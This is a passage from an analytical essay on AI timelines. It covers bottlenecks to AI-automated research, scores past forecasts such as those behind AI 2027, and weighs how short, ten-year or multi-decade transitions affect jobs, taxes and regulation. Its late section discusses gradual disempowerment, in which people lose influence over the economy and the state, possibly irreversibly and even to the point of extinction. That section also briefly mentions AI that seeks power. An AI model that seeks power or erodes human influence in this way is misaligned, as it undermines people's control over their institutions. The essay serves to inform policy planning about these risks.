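METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute that would prevent further progress within 12 months. It isn't confident of this, because its understanding changed several times as it received new information. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version.

**Experiments and chips.** Greenblatt's formula has no ceiling. With a fixed supply of machines, a hundredfold increase in labour makes software progress 12.6 times as fast, and a millionfold increase makes it about 2,000 times as fast, which is hard to believe. A different formula treats labour and compute as poorer substitutes for each other. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and the same weights, the pace of software progress is

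1 / (0.55/labour + 0.45/compute)

The table compares the two formulas when compute stays on its old trend.

| Effective labour | Pace under Greenblatt's formula | Pace if labour and compute are poor substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 12 times | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 100 times | 12.6 | 2.2 |
| No limit | No limit | 2.2 |

Under the second formula, a twelvefold gain in labour produces nearly all the acceleration that labour alone can ever produce. The two formulas give fairly similar results for a fourfold gain, so a modest speed-up is poor evidence for either. They diverge for larger gains, where only the first predicts that adding labour will keep accelerating progress substantially. An AI company could test which formula is more accurate by giving some research teams more computing power than others and comparing their progress.

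AI can loosen this limit by reducing the computing power that experiments need. It can find more efficient ways to run models, stop failing experiments early and predict results from small tests. But small tests may miss the most important improvements. According to Epoch AI, much of the measured gain in software efficiency may come from a handful of changes that help more as training runs get larger. If so, researchers have to test new ideas in large runs.

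Training also takes time, no matter how many researchers there are. Anthropic's schedule suggests that training time does not yet limit the pace of development much. The company completed training runs for one unreleased model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These runs may have overlapped or started from the same pretrained model, so a completely new generation could take longer.

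Epoch AI suggests that most software progress may come from better data, and that new algorithms contribute less than people have assumed. AI can help improve data by writing practice problems, filtering text and grading solutions. A larger role for data might therefore strengthen the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development, though mainly in fields where solutions are easy to check.

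**Research judgement.** McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. OpenAI's researchers credited people with nearly all the central ideas behind their recent models. As long as this holds, the time people need to come up with those ideas limits how much AI can speed up development overall, as Amdahl's law describes. This may change soon, because METR saw early signs that AI's independent contributions would become more important.

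Unlike the other bottlenecks, the judgement bottleneck could be removed by AI research without new factories or power stations. It may also be the last obstacle to full automation, in which case progress could speed up sharply once it is gone. Under the second formula, however, the speed-up would be small unless the supply of chips also grew.

### From automated research to AI that outdoes experts

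How long the final stage takes depends on how much progress remains and how fast it happens. Suppose AI has just automated AI research. At the ordinary pace of progress, AI that beats experts at nearly everything might still be three or ten years away.

| Distance at the ordinary pace | At 1.9 times that pace | At 3 times | At 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 19 months | 12 months | Under 4 months |
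| 10 years | 5.3 years | 3.3 years | 12 months |

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated a chance of about 60% that automated research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one through software alone, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. By these estimates, a final stage of under a year is somewhat more likely than not if three years of progress remain, but unlikely if ten remain. They relied heavily on judgement for their inputs, including how quickly ideas become harder to find.

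In its November forecasts, the AI Futures Project also considers it quite likely that the final stage will last less than a year. In the group's *AI 2027* scenario, AI doubles the pace of research in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation of Anthropic's acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The conclusion depends mostly on that condition, and a single year of faster progress isn't enough to test it. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. After METR's report, he said he had been badly wrong, and he now takes the possibility of superintelligence within one to two years much more seriously. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Both forecasts start from today, so they include the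 time needed to finish automating AI research.

Forecasters were much more cautious in 2025. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the pilot study mentioned earlier, found that they thought a threefold acceleration, defined by the growth of effective compute, was unlikely. They also answered questions about changes that people outside the AI industry would easily notice, such as an unprecedented rise in the world's energy consumption. Software could improve enormously without causing such a rise, at least until companies used it to build things.

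All the short estimates assume that skill at AI research leads quickly to skill at everything else. Hanson doubts this because he thinks clever people mostly have better brains, rather than a small set of general tricks that AI could learn in mathematics and then use everywhere. If he is right, developers might have to work on each profession separately. Hanson also argues that AI companies' revenue has plateaued, but this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's rapid growth in the third quarter of 2026.

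People who expect the final stage to last months reply that human experts learn many different jobs with the same brain. They infer that there must be methods that would let AI learn as efficiently, and that automated researchers could find them.

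## How well past forecasts have done

Nobody can score a forecast of human-level AI until the AI arrives or the predicted date passes. But the same forecasters have predicted benchmark scores, company revenue and effects on jobs, and many of those predictions can now be checked.

### The older record

In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would pass his conversation test about 30% of the time. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. But predictions like Simon's may not have been typical. A survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie suggests that most computer scientists in the 1970s didn't expect human-level AI by 2014.

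Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that gaps of fifty years between them were common. They also found some truth in the joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others. They found little support for a second theory, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying, as only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

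Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts did no better than anyone else, rests on a spreadsheet error. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the column they used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by profession. Dates 10 to 25 years ahead made up 54% of predictions by AGI researchers, 47% of those by futurists and 27% of those by other AI researchers. The data are sparse, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

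Repeatedly forecasting that human-level AI is twenty years away can be reasonable. If someone thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, their median arrival date is always twenty years away. But at that yearly rate, the chance that AI still hasn't arrived after sixty years is only one in eight, so a forecaster who had said "twenty years" since the 1950s should have lowered their yearly estimate by the 2010s.

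### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

More recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and 38 of its questions had answers by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. On AI, both expected lower benchmark scores than models achieved, and the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters underestimated progress more than the experts did.

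In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months and found a similar pattern. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders somewhat overestimated it, and what they expected in six months usually took between six and 18 months.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
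| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was above average) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters); 6 hours (Todd) | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
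| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd had not expected FrontierMath scores in the nineties until 2030. He says AI began to improve faster in 2024, but in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between the old and new trends. His forecast that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

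Some forecasters came close on some benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter, who predicted how AI would do by the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too optimistic about one programming benchmark (forecast 88%, result 81%) and too pessimistic about a cybersecurity one (forecast 62%, result 82%). Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, but even this group expected only $16 billion in combined annualised revenue from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the companies reached $30.4 billion.

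### Mathematics, the largest miss

AI Impacts' December 2024 survey asked AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054, almost thirty years away. By Todd's account, AI solved one of the seven in September 2026, less than two years after the survey, and another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

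Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that OpenAI also published solutions in October to 90 of the 500 most important open problems, using an average of three hours of computing on each. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium-class problem by December 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the breakthroughs. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

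In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate why some dates are hard to predict. People can estimate how long a project will take if it needs only hard work, but not if it needs a new insight. They took the problem's age as a hint that nobody would solve it soon. That was sensible at the time, but how long people had failed to solve it turned out to be a poor guide to how long AI would take.

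The survey's answers are also hard to reconcile. Its median date for HLMI was 2042, twelve years before its date for the mathematical problem. A machine that outperformed every living mathematician might still fail to solve a problem that none of them can solve, but probably not for twelve years. The researchers don't seem to have based their dates on a single picture of how AI would develop, which is a reason to give each date less weight. Their HLMI date isn't necessarily decades too late as well, because much of the work that HLMI covers is harder to check than mathematics.

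### Predictions that came too early

The website AI Forecast Ledger grades prominent public predictions about AI. In *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), it counts only one success among the five predictions whose outcome was settled by September 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who warns about the dangers of AI, had bet Christiano that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and a Google model did so with 35 points out of 42. The four failures were:

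- Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025;
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025;
- Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025;
- Geoffrey Hinton's, from 2016, that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years.

A site that looks for the most attention-grabbing predictions will find many bad ones, so its one-in-five figure is weak evidence about forecasters in general. The grades are also debatable. Lifland and Kokotajlo predicted that coding AIs would function more like employees in 2025 and judged this to be fairly accurate, and Altman's prediction was similar. Amodei's prediction came true at his own company, Anthropic, by November 2026, less than a year late, but Anthropic is not a typical employer of programmers.

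Hinton's failed forecast is the most useful one for anyone choosing a career, because he also said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists immediately. The number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, to about 36,000, and there is still a shortage. Hinton was predicting both what AI could do with medical images and what hospitals would then do with their radiologists, and the second prediction was the more damaging mistake.

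Most of the forecasters Todd compared correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. But the 421 forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. They predicted 2%, and the actual figure was about 0.6%.

Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, so its forecast can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at around 6%, using its own more precise definition.

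### How the authors of AI 2027 changed their dates

Daniel Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster comes partly from "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 blog post that described the next five years of AI before ChatGPT existed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the post as largely right, though its author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and so isn't a neutral judge. Kokotajlo expected US restrictions on chip exports in 2024 and an AI that could beat people at the game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda that didn't happen.

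The group's later forecasts are easier to follow because its members published them as they changed. The table gives their median dates for AGI, by which they mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Most of the dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The April 2026 dates are based on the shift of about a year and a half that the group reported that month.

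| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In November 2026 the authors gave probabilities for this milestone instead, between 35% and 65% before 2028.

In July 2025, Lifland lengthened his timeline after correcting errors in the AI Futures Project's first model and after METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down. By November, Kokotajlo thought events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. In December, the group published a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did. The group attributed much of the difference to expecting less help from AI in research before coding was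 fully automated. The Guardian and other newspapers made the change look bigger than it was by comparing the scenario's most likely year, 2027, with the new medians.

**Why timelines shortened in 2026.** In April, new measurements of time horizons led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to cut his to 4.5. Coding agents had also become much more popular, with Claude Code earning over $2.5 billion a year by February, nine months after its release. Timelines changed little in August. The big revision in November came from METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lifland and colleagues judged a speed-up of that size to be five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

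The authors moved their dates later partly because they expected less acceleration before full automation, then moved them earlier because METR found more of it. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo rated AI's contribution to research as behind schedule. It was still well behind the other measures in August, but by November they thought it was ahead of schedule. Research may really have sped up in those three months, but their assessment also changed so much because people outside the companies had been able to measure so little.

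The authors also forecast by estimating how fast events are moving compared with the scenario. In February 2026 they estimated about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. At 75%, the world had progressed as far in the sixteen months since publication as the scenario did in twelve. If that pace continued, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

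The average combines predictions that were too low with others that were too high. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then. It also predicted that AI would score 85% on a well-known programming benchmark by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently hasn't happened. The authors say their biggest error was their prediction about public attention to AI. They are grading their own work, but they published the individual predictions and grades so that others can disagree.

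### What a good record on benchmarks is worth

A forecaster predicting when human-level AI will arrive has to judge both how fast AI will improve and how much improvement would be enough. Benchmark forecasts test only the judgement about how fast AI will improve.

In Epoch AI's results, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. Someone who doubts that benchmarks reflect real work can also expect rapid gains on them and still give a late date. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. If both forecast a score correctly, that does not help settle their disagreement about the date.

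Armstrong and Sotala's explanation for poor expert forecasts applies here too. Experts predict well when they quickly find out whether they were right. Todd noticed two mistakes in his benchmark forecasts by the end of 2025 and did better afterwards. Nobody has had such quick feedback on a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive.

Mathematics is a partial test of whether benchmark scores lead to real achievements. Todd had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, but the gap closed within months. This counts in favour of people who extrapolate from benchmarks, at least where answers are easy to check. Revenue also counts in their favour. Employment has so far matched what people who forecast later dates expected, but most people who forecast early dates didn't predict mass unemployment by 2026 either.

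About half of the survey that Epoch AI analysed concerned benchmarks related to AI research, the work that AI companies are trying hardest to automate. Organisers of forecasting surveys prefer questions that will have a clear numerical answer within a year or two, and few questions about whether AI can run a department would meet that standard. They also tend to choose benchmarks on which AI still does badly. If the current score is 2%, it can fall by at most two points but rise by up to 98, so nearly all the big surprises will come from faster progress than expected.

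Todd missed on both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro because he underestimated how long the faster trend would last. Anyone who had assumed it would continue would have looked skilful on a dozen questions at once. Equally, someone who predicted slow progress every year from 1970 to 2000 would have built an excellent record without understanding what would happen next. The last 18 months are strong evidence that forecasters underestimated progress in this period, but because the questions depend on the same trend, the results are closer to one test of a forecaster's skill than to twelve separate tests.

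This makes it risky to correct for the bias mechanically. If superforecasters underestimated progress for 2026, it's reasonable to expect later milestones sooner than they do, but we can't work out how many years sooner from the size of the error on FrontierMath. Armstrong's *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* describes a study of five well-known predictions that found experts generally overconfident and recommended wider ranges. Todd's results support the same advice, since a forecaster who widened their range after 2025 would have been less surprised by 2026 than one who only moved the middle of it.

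### Is frequent revision a fault?

Forecasters should change their dates when they learn something important, and Kokotajlo's has moved in both directions as the evidence changed. A long series of revisions in the same direction is more worrying, because it suggests that each one was too small. Lifland's median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, then 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and, in April 2025, 2031. He says that in 2021 he was discounting early dates because he thought people who chose to work on AI were inclined to believe them. That suspicion was reasonable, but he seems to have discounted the evidence for too long.

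A forecaster's median also moves later just because time passes and AGI hasn't arrived. If the forecaster thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, the median moves one year later each year. Kokotajlo's median moved roughly two and a half years later in the nine months after April 2025, so most of that change came from new evidence or new reasoning.

New evidence doesn't always make a forecast more certain. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its uncertainty should shrink on average as data come in, but could grow if AGI started to look further away, because the remaining probability would be spread over more years. In August, Lifland still trusted his own judgement over the group's first model. The model had put a slightly stronger version of the Automated Coder in December 2028, while his own median was 2030. Three months later he expected a Superhuman AI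 Researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. If this newer forecast is right, the model's date was too late and his 2030 median was even further off.

Changes this large are awkward for anyone who planned around the median. In January 2026 Lifland's median for AGI was nine years away, and by November his group thought it might well arrive within about fourteen months. The full range of his forecast moved less abruptly. In August he had already given a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027, so someone who had also planned for that possibility would have had less to change.

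## What a short or a long transition means for social planning

The length of the transition matters to planners at least as much as the date when human-level AI arrives. A claims handler who loses a job in 2030 can probably find another if most employers are still hiring, but not if millions of office workers lose theirs in the same year. Schools, tax systems and regulators also take years to change, so a measure that works over a thirty-year transition may have no effect if the transition lasts only three years.

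Current forecasts suggest three rough lengths for the transition. If AI companies automate their research in 2027 and the resulting AI can largely install itself, the transition could take under three years. Goldman Sachs assumes about ten years, though for a transition that displaces far fewer workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect several decades.

### Retirements and layoffs

Suppose an occupation employs 1,000 people of evenly spread ages, each with a 40-year career. Every year 25 of them, or 2.5%, retire. If the occupation loses 30% of its jobs over 20 years, employment falls by about 1.8% a year (1 − 0.7^(1/20)), and employers can make all the cuts by not replacing some of the people who retire. If the same loss takes three years, employment falls by 11% a year, and employers must lay people off even if they stop hiring.

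| Time taken to lose 300 of 1,000 jobs | Yearly fall in employment | Retirements | Minimum layoffs | New people hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.8% | 500 | 0 | 200 |
| 10 years | 3.5% | 250 | 50 | 0 |
| 3 years | 11% | 75 | 225 | 0 |

The slow decline still harms people. Employers would normally have hired 500 people over those 20 years, but they hire 300 fewer. Those 300 young people have to find another occupation, and they would not appear in layoff figures.

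The example leaves out people who move to other occupations. Such moves make a decline easier to absorb, but only while other occupations are hiring. The example also assumes a steady decline. If 200 of the 300 jobs disappeared in the three years after a good product went on sale, employers would have to lay off at least 125 people, even if the other 100 jobs lasted much longer.

Job losses could also be much larger than 30% by the end of the transition. If 25 workers retire each year and nobody is hired, the occupation would take 32 years to lose 80% of its jobs without layoffs.

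### Under three years

Retraining is unlikely to help much in a transition this short. A worker who loses a job in the first year and takes a two-year course finishes as the transition ends, when AI may be able to do the new job too. Colleges would also have too few places. If they could retrain 40 people a year from the occupation in the example, they would need more than five years to retrain the 225 who had been laid off. Sarma and colleagues warn that, if AI automates office work quickly enough, comparable new jobs may not appear in time.

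Governments can get money to people much faster by raising benefits and sending payments through existing systems, as many did during the pandemic in 2020. But unemployment insurance usually requires a work record, so it misses graduates who never got a first job. It also tends to run out after some months, because its designers expected people to find other work.

Sarma and colleagues point out that governments need years of legislative and administrative work to fund larger unemployment benefits, expand retraining or create benefits that workers keep when they change employers. A government that waits until layoffs begin will have to rely on its existing programs.

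School reform can't affect a three-year transition, because nearly everyone who will work during it has already left school or is about to. Universities could still help students partway through a long course by letting them pause, switch subjects or leave with a shorter qualification.

In a three-year transition, regulators would depend mostly on existing laws, such as those on product safety, professional licensing and liability. They could issue emergency rules but would have little time to find out whether a rule worked before AI changed again. For dangerous capabilities, Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments assume the shorter of the plausible timelines and evaluate models before release. Only governments that already employed the necessary experts could do these evaluations well in that time.

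### About ten years

Over ten years, the occupation in the example has 50 people to retrain, and 40 places a year are enough for them. Karger and colleagues cite evidence that support for displaced workers can succeed. A study of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for people who lose their jobs to foreign competition, found that the programme shortened unemployment by almost four months and raised workers' total earnings by more than $18,000. But those workers were looking for jobs in an economy where most occupations weren't shrinking.

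Karger and colleagues also asked economists which policies they supported. About 72% favoured retraining for workers affected by AI, 37% favoured a universal basic income and 14% favoured a job guarantee. The general public supported all three. The economists' preferences fit their forecast that most people will still be working in 2050. If AI took over most office jobs within three years, the case for a basic income would be much stronger.

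A long course of study may barely pay for itself if the transition lasts ten years. Suppose a three-year course costs a student $90,000 in fees and lost pay, then adds $15,000 a year to their salary until the transition ends. The student needs six working years to recover the cost. If they start the course as the transition begins, they break even after nine years, so a ten-year transition leaves them with a gain of only $15,000. They would gain $315,000 in a thirty-year transition and lose the whole $90,000 in a three-year one. In reality, the extra pay would fade at different times in different occupations.

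School reform would help only the youngest workers. If a government agrees on a new curriculum in the second year of the transition and schools introduce it in the fourth for pupils aged 14, those pupils enter the labour market at 18, in about the eighth year.

Ten years is long enough to change what governments tax. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that payments for labour have made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century. Suppose a government taxes labour income at 30% and all other income at 15%. With labour's share at 60% and a GDP of 100, it collects 18 + 6 = 24. If labour's share falls to 40% and GDP stays the same, revenue falls to 21. If AI also makes GDP 30% larger, revenue rises to about 27. Automation can therefore increase revenue without any change in tax rates, although more people will need government support.

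Existing tax rules may also encourage too much automation. Karger and colleagues cite Abbott and Bogenschneider, who found that tax systems let firms deduct the cost of automation while taxing labour. A legislature could correct this within ten years. It could also pass a law on who is liable when AI wrongly refuses an insurance claim, see how the law works for a few years and then amend it.

### Several decades

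If the transition takes several decades, employers can make many of their job cuts by not replacing people who retire, and the main problem is finding work for young people. Universities can expand or close courses as they see which graduates get jobs. Some people who begin a career at the start of the transition will retire before it ends, so long training can still be worthwhile.

Pensions are harder to adjust, because someone who starts work at 25 may still be drawing a pension at 90. Many countries pay today's pensioners by taxing today's wages. If labour's share of GDP fell from 60% to 40% over thirty years, the average drop would be about two-thirds of a percentage point a year. A government could make up for that with small yearly changes to other taxes, but it could also easily leave such a small loss to the next government.

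In a long transition, regulators would have time to correct mistakes and copy rules that worked in other countries. They could require firms to test AI in a few hospitals for five years before introducing it in the rest, a requirement that would be pointless if the transition lasted only three years.

### Why firms might automate too fast

Firms choose how fast to automate based on their own costs and profits. Economists have found several reasons why that speed might be too fast for society as a whole.

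*Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) models an economy in which robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. People choose one kind of work before their careers begin and can't change later. The government wants to help routine workers, but it can see only what people earn, not what work they do. If it is generous to everyone with a low income, some highly paid non-routine workers will work fewer hours to qualify. A tax on robots narrows the gap in hourly pay between the two groups, which makes working less to qualify less tempting and lets the government be more generous.

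In their calculations, the best robot tax is 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second and 1% in the third. It then drops to zero, because the workers who had already chosen their occupations have retired and younger people could choose non-routine work. This result depends on non-routine work being available. Human-level AI would do that work too, so waiting for one generation to retire would no longer solve the problem.

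The policy also requires governments to keep a promise to stop taxing robots. Each future government would be tempted to continue the tax to help the routine workers of its time, but if young people expected that, fewer would choose non-routine work. Guerreiro and colleagues reject Bill Gates's better-known argument that a robot tax should replace the tax revenue lost when robots take jobs. In their model, automation raises total tax revenue.

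In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) assume that displaced workers take time to find a new occupation, are less productive in it, and can borrow little against their future wages. Their income therefore drops when they have little other money to live on. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate, so the government can make the economy more efficient by slowing them down, even if it has no wish to reduce inequality.

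Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to US data, including wages in different occupations since 1980. Without intervention, automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level. The best policy extends this to 22 years with a tax on automation that starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25.

Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption. Other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%, which leaves an overall gain of 0.20%. Beraja and Zorzi estimated the overall gain at about 4% in a 2022 draft, so the estimate depends heavily on how they set up the model.

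Governments could pay displaced workers instead of slowing automation. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that giving these workers the same benefit in cash as they would get from slower automation would cost about $20,000 each. Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would remove roughly 10 million jobs by 2050 in their rapid scenario. Paying that many workers would cost about $200 billion.

Both the tax and the payments are meant to help people until they earn a decent wage again. If AI took over their new jobs too, a delay would only postpone the loss, and they would need permanent support.

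*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a new technology that speeds up growth but may turn out to have harmful uses, and that industries may be unable to abandon once they have adopted it. The paper gives the example of AI in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it had proved harmful to learning. In the model, people become more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without disaster. The best policy is to adopt it first where the harm would be smallest, then speed up adoption as confidence grows.

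Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful and that, if it is, the harm appears at a rate of 10% a year. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's rule for updating beliefs, the odds that it is harmful are multiplied by e^(−0.1t) after t years without harm. The chance falls to 16% after three years, 8% after ten and 1% after thirty. A society that finished adopting AI within three years would have learned very little about its dangers beforehand.

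Their model also implies that if the possible harm is large, faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so rapid improvement raises the possible loss. A short delay, meanwhile, sacrifices little growth compared with all that is still to come.

Firms adopt the technology too quickly in this model because they don't pay for all the harm they cause. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend taxes that differ by industry. Where those aren't practical, they suggest banning the technology in the riskiest industries until the danger looks small enough.

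A crucial assumption is that people learn about the danger equally fast however many industries adopt the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, replies that if regulators learn about harm by watching AI in use, faster adoption is usually better, especially if firms can reverse it. Faster adoption brings both the benefits and the problems sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists disruption to education and the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess until AI is in real use.

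Gans is right that regulators can't learn much from an unused product, but they can often learn from a small trial. A few dozen schools could show whether AI harms learning before every school adopts it. Trials are much less useful for studying effects on jobs. If one firm automates its claims department, the staff can look for work at other insurers, so the trial wouldn't show what happens when all insurers automate at once.

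**Wages may rise and then collapse.** In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh argue that wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Automation lets machines do tasks that used to need people, which makes workers less scarce. Investment adds machines, which makes workers scarcer as long as some tasks still need them. If automation outpaces investment by too much, people compete with machines for the same tasks, and their wages fall to the return on a machine doing the same work.

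The speed of automation determines how long workers have before wages collapse. In the simulation where full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. When it takes 20 years, wages grow slightly at first and then collapse before the 20 years are up. Both results assume that human tasks have a maximum complexity, which machines eventually reach.

In another simulation, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse early, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. Workers would need income support for most of a decade, but not permanently. In the third year, a government would find it hard to tell whether the collapse was temporary or permanent.

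Korinek and Suh also study a government that limits automation to keep wages growing. In their 20-year scenario, the government doesn't need to act until year 14. The limit reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy produces only a tiny fraction of what it could. At that point people might be better off if the government allowed full automation and shared the proceeds, provided they could trust it to keep sharing them.

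### Why a long transition is not simply safer

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could rely on that. They argue that governments and companies serve people's interests largely because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and so need less public support.

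Kulveit and colleagues use the term gradual disempowerment for a process in which people slowly lose influence over the economy and the state. This could happen without a sudden takeover, or even any AI that seeks power, as managers, officials and customers each chose AI because it was cheaper or better. The researchers think the loss could become irreversible and might even end in human extinction.

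A long transition could hide a decline in people's share of income and influence, because they might still grow richer every year. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, a government that watched only wages would see them grow in the early years and might decide it had nothing to prepare for. Workers who still did essential tasks could stop production by striking, but there would be fewer of them and more unemployed people who might replace them.

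Expecting AI to take over certain work could also make the people who do it easier to replace. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms and individuals will stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. If fewer people train as accountants for this reason, firms will have fewer accountants to hire and more reason to use AI. This would hardly matter over a three-year transition, since most trained people would still be working, but over thirty years a profession could disappear before AI was good enough to replace it.

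The usual remedies have weaknesses. A basic income would protect people from poverty but leave them dependent on a state that no longer relied on their taxes. Laws that require human oversight become more tempting to evade as AI improves, and countries that impose them may fall behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits mostly as stopgaps and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment.

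A longer transition also gives people more years to misuse powerful AI before society has adapted to it. If the chance of a catastrophic misuse were 1% a year, the total risk would be about 3% over three years but 26% over thirty. However, powerful AI would still exist after the transition, so a short transition reduces the total risk only if the world is better defended once it is over.

The best argument for a long transition is that people can use the time to learn and make corrections. If the yearly chance of catastrophe started at 1% but better defences halved it every five years, the total over thirty years would be about 7%, compared with 26% if the yearly chance stayed at 1%. Citizens could also use the years in which governments still needed them to secure rights that would be hard to take away later, such as a guaranteed share of AI profits. In a three-year transition, they would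 have at most one election in which to demand this.

*Gradual Disempowerment* warns mainly about a world in which nobody needs human work. A short transition leads to that world sooner, so the slow loss of human influence the paper describes is a reason to use a long transition well, not to prefer a short one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises two such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving for ten years while most people still had jobs, voters could respond to the first effects before losing more influence.

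### Planning without knowing the length

Some measures are worth having however long the transition lasts. Sarma and colleagues include technical experts in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, good tracking of what AI can do, and international forums for coordination. A payment system that can reach every adult, including people with no work record, is also worth having, because it would be essential in a three-year transition and useful in an ordinary recession.

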